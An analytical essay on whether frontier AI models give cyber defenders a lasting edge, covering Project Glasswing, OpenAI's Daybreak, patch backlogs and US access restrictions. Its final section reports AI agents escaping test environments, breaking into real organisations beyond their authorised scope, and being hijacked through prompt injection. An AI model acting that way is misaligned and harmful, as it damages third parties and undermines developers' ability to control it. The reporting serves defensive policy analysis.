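An attacker needs only one unprotected way into a system, but then usually has to complete several more steps without being noticed. If an attack has ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of detecting each one, the attack goes unnoticed 35% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 30% per step reduces this to 3%. Better monitoring can therefore make up for some missed flaws.

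Monitoring may get harder, though. Intruders often communicate with an operator outside the network, which gives defenders a chance to spot them. Such communication helped investigators uncover the extent of Russia's compromise of SolarWinds software. An AI system that could adapt to the network without outside instructions would send fewer signals for defenders to detect.

How much this objection matters also depends on the damage one successful attack can do. A bank can survive some fraud, so a defence that stops 99% of it is very valuable. But a single engineered pandemic could be a catastrophe, even if defenders had stopped the previous 99 attempts.

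Withers raises a different problem with cost. Older automated security tools cost very little to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. The best AI models are expensive to run, and they often do better when they run for longer. Suppose a thorough check costs $1,000 per program and a company uses 5,000 programs. Checking them all costs $5 million, but an attacker can choose one and check it for $1,000. Even with a much smaller total budget, the attacker can spend far more on that program than the defender can.

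Prices are falling quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough to help the company much before attackers can download a similar model. Withers reports that the price of using a model with a given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At a tenfold yearly decline, the company's bill would still be about $2.3 million after four months, the average open-weight lag in early 2026.

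Defenders can reduce the cost by sharing the work. If one organisation checks a widely used piece of software, everyone who installs the fix benefits, so 1,000 companies don't each have to pay for the same check. Sharing doesn't help with software a company wrote for itself, or with the way it has set up its network. Defenders can also reserve the most expensive model for their most important systems, although attackers may then look for a way in through less important ones.

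Reliability matters more to defenders than to attackers. A criminal whose model fails nine times out of ten can profit from the tenth attempt, but a company can't let its security system shut down the business every week. An automated defence also gives attackers something new to exploit. If a system isolates part of a network whenever it detects suspicious activity, an attacker could trigger it to lock out the security team.

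A more serious possibility is that developers can't control their most capable models, which Pilz and colleagues note would make those models hard to use for defence. If the leaders slowed down to make their models safer, others could narrow the gap. If they decided not to deploy a dangerous model, rising compute efficiency would eventually let someone else build one. Developers can lower the risk by giving a model a narrow task, such as proposing fixes for people to review, but the review takes time that defenders may not have.

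Whether wider access makes this worse depends on how the danger arises. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* distinguishes two possibilities. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk grows as more developers have powerful models. But if the defensive efforts of many systems add up, those developers' models could protect each other's users.

Finally, companies may not want to provide the defence. A developer can sell security tools to banks, but the volunteers who maintain the free software those banks rely on may be unable to pay. Most of the benefit of protecting that software goes to people who don't buy from the developer. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may have to commission defensive work.

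Even a developer willing to defend others against weaker models may lack permission to do so. A useful defence might need access to sensitive networks and the authority to act on them without human approval. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might mean monitoring their private messages. Governments would have to decide when such access is worth the loss of privacy and control, which could take longer than the technical work.

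### Policies for the time before a capability spreads

Most of the policies proposed for this period would change one part of the inequality above. Defenders need to notice the danger sooner, build and deploy their defences faster, or delay the spread.

Oversight of large investors is meant to provide earlier warning. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require developers of advanced models to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results. Governments could also monitor the largest computing clusters, where developers train most of the strongest models. Withers wants Congress to give a government body the power to run or require such tests, with training compute as a first filter for which models to examine.

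Voluntary reporting has sometimes been too slow for this purpose. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public months before it published detailed evaluations of the model's hacking skills, and xAI released Grok 4 more than a month before its safety documents. Mandatory reporting could fix that, but a filter based on training compute would still miss small specialised models. A reporting rule that the US government proposed in 2024 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a million times as many as were used to train AlphaFold.

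In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues for preparing society more broadly. She calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer without slowing anyone down. Modest delays in releasing open-weight models can also lengthen it.

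Toner suggests using the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models into widely used security software and plan for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many strains of flu. She presents these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also treats adaptation as necessary alongside restrictions on what models can do.

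Some people argue that the leaders can always use their best models to defend against weaker ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but only as part of a wider effort. That seems right, because many of her measures would still help if the leaders' advantage turned out to be small. But they are large projects, and a few months' buffer is very short for retraining an industry or building vaccine factories. She accepts that the approach could fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive at once.

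Giving defenders earlier access to new models is a narrower way to gain time. Withers suggests that AI developers could first use a powerful tool to look for flaws in especially important software, and release the tool widely only after the software's makers have had time to fix them. But everyone outside the chosen group has to wait, and attackers may eventually target them too. Each additional organisation with access makes a leak more likely. Trusted researchers need access as well, because without experiments on advanced models, regulators can't judge whether a capability favours attackers.

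If defenders can't realistically counter a capability, the remaining option is to restrict its spread. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare ways to do this before they need them, possibly including moratoria on specific areas of research. Heim and Pilz suggest that governments could also "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

Toner objects to restrictions meant to last indefinitely. A government can track the few computing clusters large enough to train the best model. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land became a suspect because soil naturally contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government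 Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls were enormously costly, but at least somewhat feasible to enforce because weapons depended on enriched uranium.

The disagreement is smaller when restrictions are temporary. Toner supports limited delays, and she finds that many people who call for nonproliferation mean a delay of a year or two. For capabilities that heavily favour attackers, though, a delay helps only if defenders can eventually use the time to build defences. If no adequate defence against an engineered pathogen is possible, Toner's approach offers no good solution, and the case for trying to maintain a restriction is much stronger despite its drawbacks.

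Such a restriction would need international support. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in the dialogue consider whether their governments could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors. Developers could also agree to pause work on a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues expect a pause to work only while few developers can reach that capability, and as compute efficiency rises, more developers would have to agree.

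## Defence in practice: who has been able to use the strongest models

The idea that leaders can use better models to defend against weaker ones had its first real trial in cyber security. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable.

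One of the flaws the model found, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and Anthropic hadn't trained it on security tasks. This fits the premise that large investors reach dangerous capabilities first, at least when those capabilities come from general-purpose models.

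### Who Anthropic admitted

The first partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic later said it had about 50 partners in total. At first the partners had to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic relaxed that condition in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

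In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many work in power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A partner's customers benefit from its fixes without access to the model, so 200 well-chosen organisations can protect many others. But most organisations also have their own software and networks, which nobody else will check. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. The partners were at most about one in a thousand of that number.

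### How long the advantage lasted

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received early access to test Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and did so in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended company network.

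AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Both companies' models date from April, so OpenAI matched Anthropic's first result on this test within weeks. With only ten attempts each, the difference between six and three could easily be luck. A second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead. The later version of Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts, and no model had solved it before.

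In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. The first sign of this came sooner, when the open-weight Kimi K3 completed one run of "The Last Ones" in July, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement. Its much weaker results against a modern browser suggest that the advantage lasted longer for harder tasks.

So the defenders had a few months before attackers could download a model that sometimes did what Mythos Preview had done in April. Whether that was long enough depends on how quickly defenders could fix the flaws they found and get the fixes installed on people's machines.

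### What happened to the flaws

In their first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high-severity or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them that serious. Most of these results are hard to check, because companies don't publish details until users have had time to install a fix.

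Mozilla's result is more informative because it includes fixes as well as discoveries. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded some earlier totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

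| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. At the average pace between those dates, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms, maintainers won't fix some of the others, and Anthropic misses some patches that projects release without an announcement.

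An outside count is much less favourable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 findings are marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings that is separate from the dashboard. That was 15 more than two months earlier, on 8 September, when VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. The dashboard shows another 208 fixes over those two months, so the claim that fixing had stalled depends on which record is right.

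VulnCheck, a security company, also criticises the roughly 1,670 findings that the ledger marks as duplicates, which it takes as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) instead defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. On that definition, the duplicates make the early totals look inflated but don't show that other people found the flaws first.

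Better evidence of that comes from the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely. They have seen several cases of another researcher independently finding a flaw that AI tools had already identified, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). An attacker could presumably do the same, so a flaw waiting for a fix is dangerous even if whoever found it keeps it secret.

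VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws, of which attackers have exploited only two, or about 0.5%. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. By comparison, about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, or 0.2%, are on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The two figures use different lists, but they give no reason to think the flaws Anthropic found are unusually harmless. Attackers might also have exploited some of the others if nobody had fixed them.

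### Which step is slowest

Finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws, or 17%, and Anthropic calls this human review the limiting step. The firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. That figure includes flaws someone had already reported and ones maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates the share of reports that lead to something useful.

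Anthropic can skip the review and send findings directly to maintainers, as it has done with 3,225 findings, but somebody still has to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that 19 of the first 34 Stenberg analysed weren't security flaws and that he confirmed six as minor. Curl may not be typical, and its code may have fewer serious flaws left than most. Still, rejecting false alarms takes time that maintainers could spend writing fixes.

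The next limit is the number of people who can write and test fixes. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

Companies that own their code have done much better at fixing flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans a customer's own code and suggests repairs, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use. This suggests that having paid staff and control of the code can matter more than having the strongest model.

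The number of flaws Microsoft fixes has grown even more, to over 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, from an average of about 100 a month the year before. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. But every organisation that runs the software has to test and install those fixes, which Hackaday says has put administrators in an unenviable position.

Attackers need less time than before to turn a published fix into an exploit. In November, Google reported that at least one group had fully automated this step with an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Yet exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to a Moody's finding that Poireault's magazine reported in October.

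Administrators can start with the few flaws on the US government's list. But the government adds a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, which can leave very little time to respond. When attackers began using a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH in November, the government gave its agencies three days to install the fix.

One response is to install fixes with less testing. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This saves time, but customers take on the risk that a patch breaks something.

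The slowest step therefore depends on who owns the software. For open-source projects, it is checking reports and writing fixes. A company like Microsoft can do both quickly, so the slowest step is now getting customers to install the fixes. A stronger model helps with writing fixes and perhaps with checking them, but a hospital still has to find a time when it can restart its servers.

Early access to the strongest model doesn't guarantee that a company will find important flaws before attackers do. Broadcom was among the first Glasswing partners. By early September, suspected Chinese spies were exploiting a previously unknown flaw in its VMware vCenter software, which companies use to manage their servers. Broadcom released a fix more than two months later. It isn't publicly known whether Broadcom had checked that code with Mythos Preview.

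One thorough search does not find every flaw. Months after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, OpenAI's researchers used a newer model to find 81 more Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as serious. Some may be in code written since then, but any that were already there show that a stronger model can find what an earlier frontier model missed, which gives defenders a reason to want each new generation.

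### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI offered wider access, but at different levels. It launched its Daybreak programme for approved defenders in May and split it into two tiers in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's main models for common defensive tasks. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work, such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, the first of the August releases, as limited to approved users.

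GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship, may refuse hacking requests even when a defender makes them. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a version trained for authorised security research. Only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, and OpenAI planned to admit the rest of that tier over the following weeks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users. All three had worked with Mythos Preview, so the same well-connected organisations tend to get each new model first.

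| 2026 | Model or service | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| August | Mythos 5, through Claude Security | Enterprise customers, to scan their own code |
| September | Daybreak, both tiers | About 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers |

Access widened greatly over these months, but the most widely available options were less capable models or a restricted service such as Claude Security. SecurityWeek reports that since August, Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan code and list flaws with suggested fixes, without letting customers use the model directly. A company can get much of the defensive benefit this way, while a criminal who signs up gets little that would help attack somebody else.

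Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, while a defender's nominally stronger model may refuse the task. In that case, the leading developer's technical advantage may not help the defender at all.

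### Who pays

Money is another barrier. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. Most volunteer projects could not afford such a search.

OpenAI says it does this work for free. It sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which should save them time if the patches are good. These are the company's own figures, with limited independent verification. Even so, they weaken the objection that companies won't defend software whose maintainers can't pay. Firms with spare compute have defended Linux and hundreds of other projects, though they choose which projects to help and could stop at any time.

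In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise access for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source projects can apply. The money is credit for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). The offer therefore also brings OpenAI new users, some of whom may later have to pay.

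Organisations that receive credits still need staff to check and install fixes. OpenAI is addressing this with a pilot that offers training and hands-on help to American public bodies and water systems, but it hasn't said how many organisations take part. Anthropic's equivalent is $35 million in credits for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that part of it will pay for patching and part for designs that rule out whole classes of attack.

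### Why falling prices may not be enough

In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that small organisations can't rely on waiting for the strongest models to get cheaper. Efficiency gains may make the capabilities of Mythos very cheap in a year, but they won't make its successor cheaper than Mythos was, so a buyer who needs the best model will still face a high price. This is how the difference between the access effect and the performance effect looks to a customer.

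Leicht expects access to get scarcer for other reasons too. An AI company needs scarce chips to serve each additional customer, whereas a software company can sell another licence at almost no cost. Developers also worry that strangers will misuse their models or train rival models on the output. The US government may also decide who gets access.

His point about price doesn't always hold. GPT-6 Astra tied with a much more expensive rival on the Artificial Analysis index in September, so competition can lower the price even at the frontier. But a lower price doesn't help anyone the developer refuses to give access to.

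How much a defender loses by using last year's model depends on the attacker. A small charity's attackers may well use cheap models, and the charity could find many of the same flaws with an equally cheap one. Anthropic says that generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws. Leicht's argument is stronger for a national power grid, because a hostile state may have a model close to the frontier and enough compute to run many copies of it.

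### Governments outside the United States

Leicht describes officials in allied capitals reading the list of Glasswing partners in April and finding only a limited selection of American corporations. The June expansion partly addressed this, but ten days later foreign users learned how insecure their access was.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, so American defenders lost them too. Its other models, presumably including Mythos Preview, were unaffected.

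Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and the government's letter gave no details. By August, Mythos 5 was in use again, at least through Claude Security.

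*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Under such an order, a foreign hospital or ministry whose defence depends on an American model could lose that defence in an afternoon, and its own government would have no part in the decision.

The British government is better placed than most because AISI tests new models early, but early access for testing doesn't guarantee that British hospitals can use those models in an emergency. OpenAI said in September that it would extend its subsidised programme to partner countries within weeks, and Anthropic has said it will work with allied governments to expand Glasswing. There is little public evidence that any government outside the United States has a binding guarantee.

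Leicht proposes that allies bargain for access to frontier models. A country could offer an American AI company cheap energy for a data centre on its territory in return for a contractual right to the company's frontier models. If the company broke the contract, its expensive data centre would lose power. If Washington tried to cut off the country's access, the company would have a reason to lobby against the decision. This could work for a country with spare energy and land, but many smaller states have neither. They would depend on fixes that others choose to share and on models that are no longer at the frontier.

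The American government also has mixed motives as a gatekeeper. Leicht points out that its intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret for their own use. They might prefer to learn which flaws a new model can find before defenders abroad start fixing them.

### When the defender is the danger

In 2026, agents belonging to the leading developers broke into real organisations during tests. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI's 5.6 models carried out several unauthorised hacks over the summer. In one, they escaped from a test environment and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code. The developers were running their own models, the strongest available, so the break-ins did not depend on anyone stealing or misusing them.

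This weakens the premise that a stronger model makes a safer defender. A model that can find a way into a client's network can also find a way into someone else's, so its developer has to control it as well as own it. The summer's events showed that the leading developers couldn't always control their models, even in their own tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their newer models behave better. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its authorised scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At the lower rate, 100,000 runs would still produce about 70 violations. OpenAI's training included a simulation of the summer's main incident, so the model may do better in tests that resemble it than in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported fewer escapes from controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved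 Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

An attacker might also take over a defensive agent by hiding instructions in the files or messages it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Training agents on more examples of such attacks doesn't reliably help. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, agents retrained on a larger set of these examples became easier to hijack in three of four tests.

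Claude Security carries much less risk than an agent that monitors a live network and responds to intruders by itself, because it only reads code and proposes fixes that a person must approve. The autonomous agent needs far more freedom, so the good results with Firefox and other code are little evidence of whether it would be safe. Requiring human approval is a sensible precaution, but it takes more skilled reviewers, and there are already too few to check the flaws that the models find.
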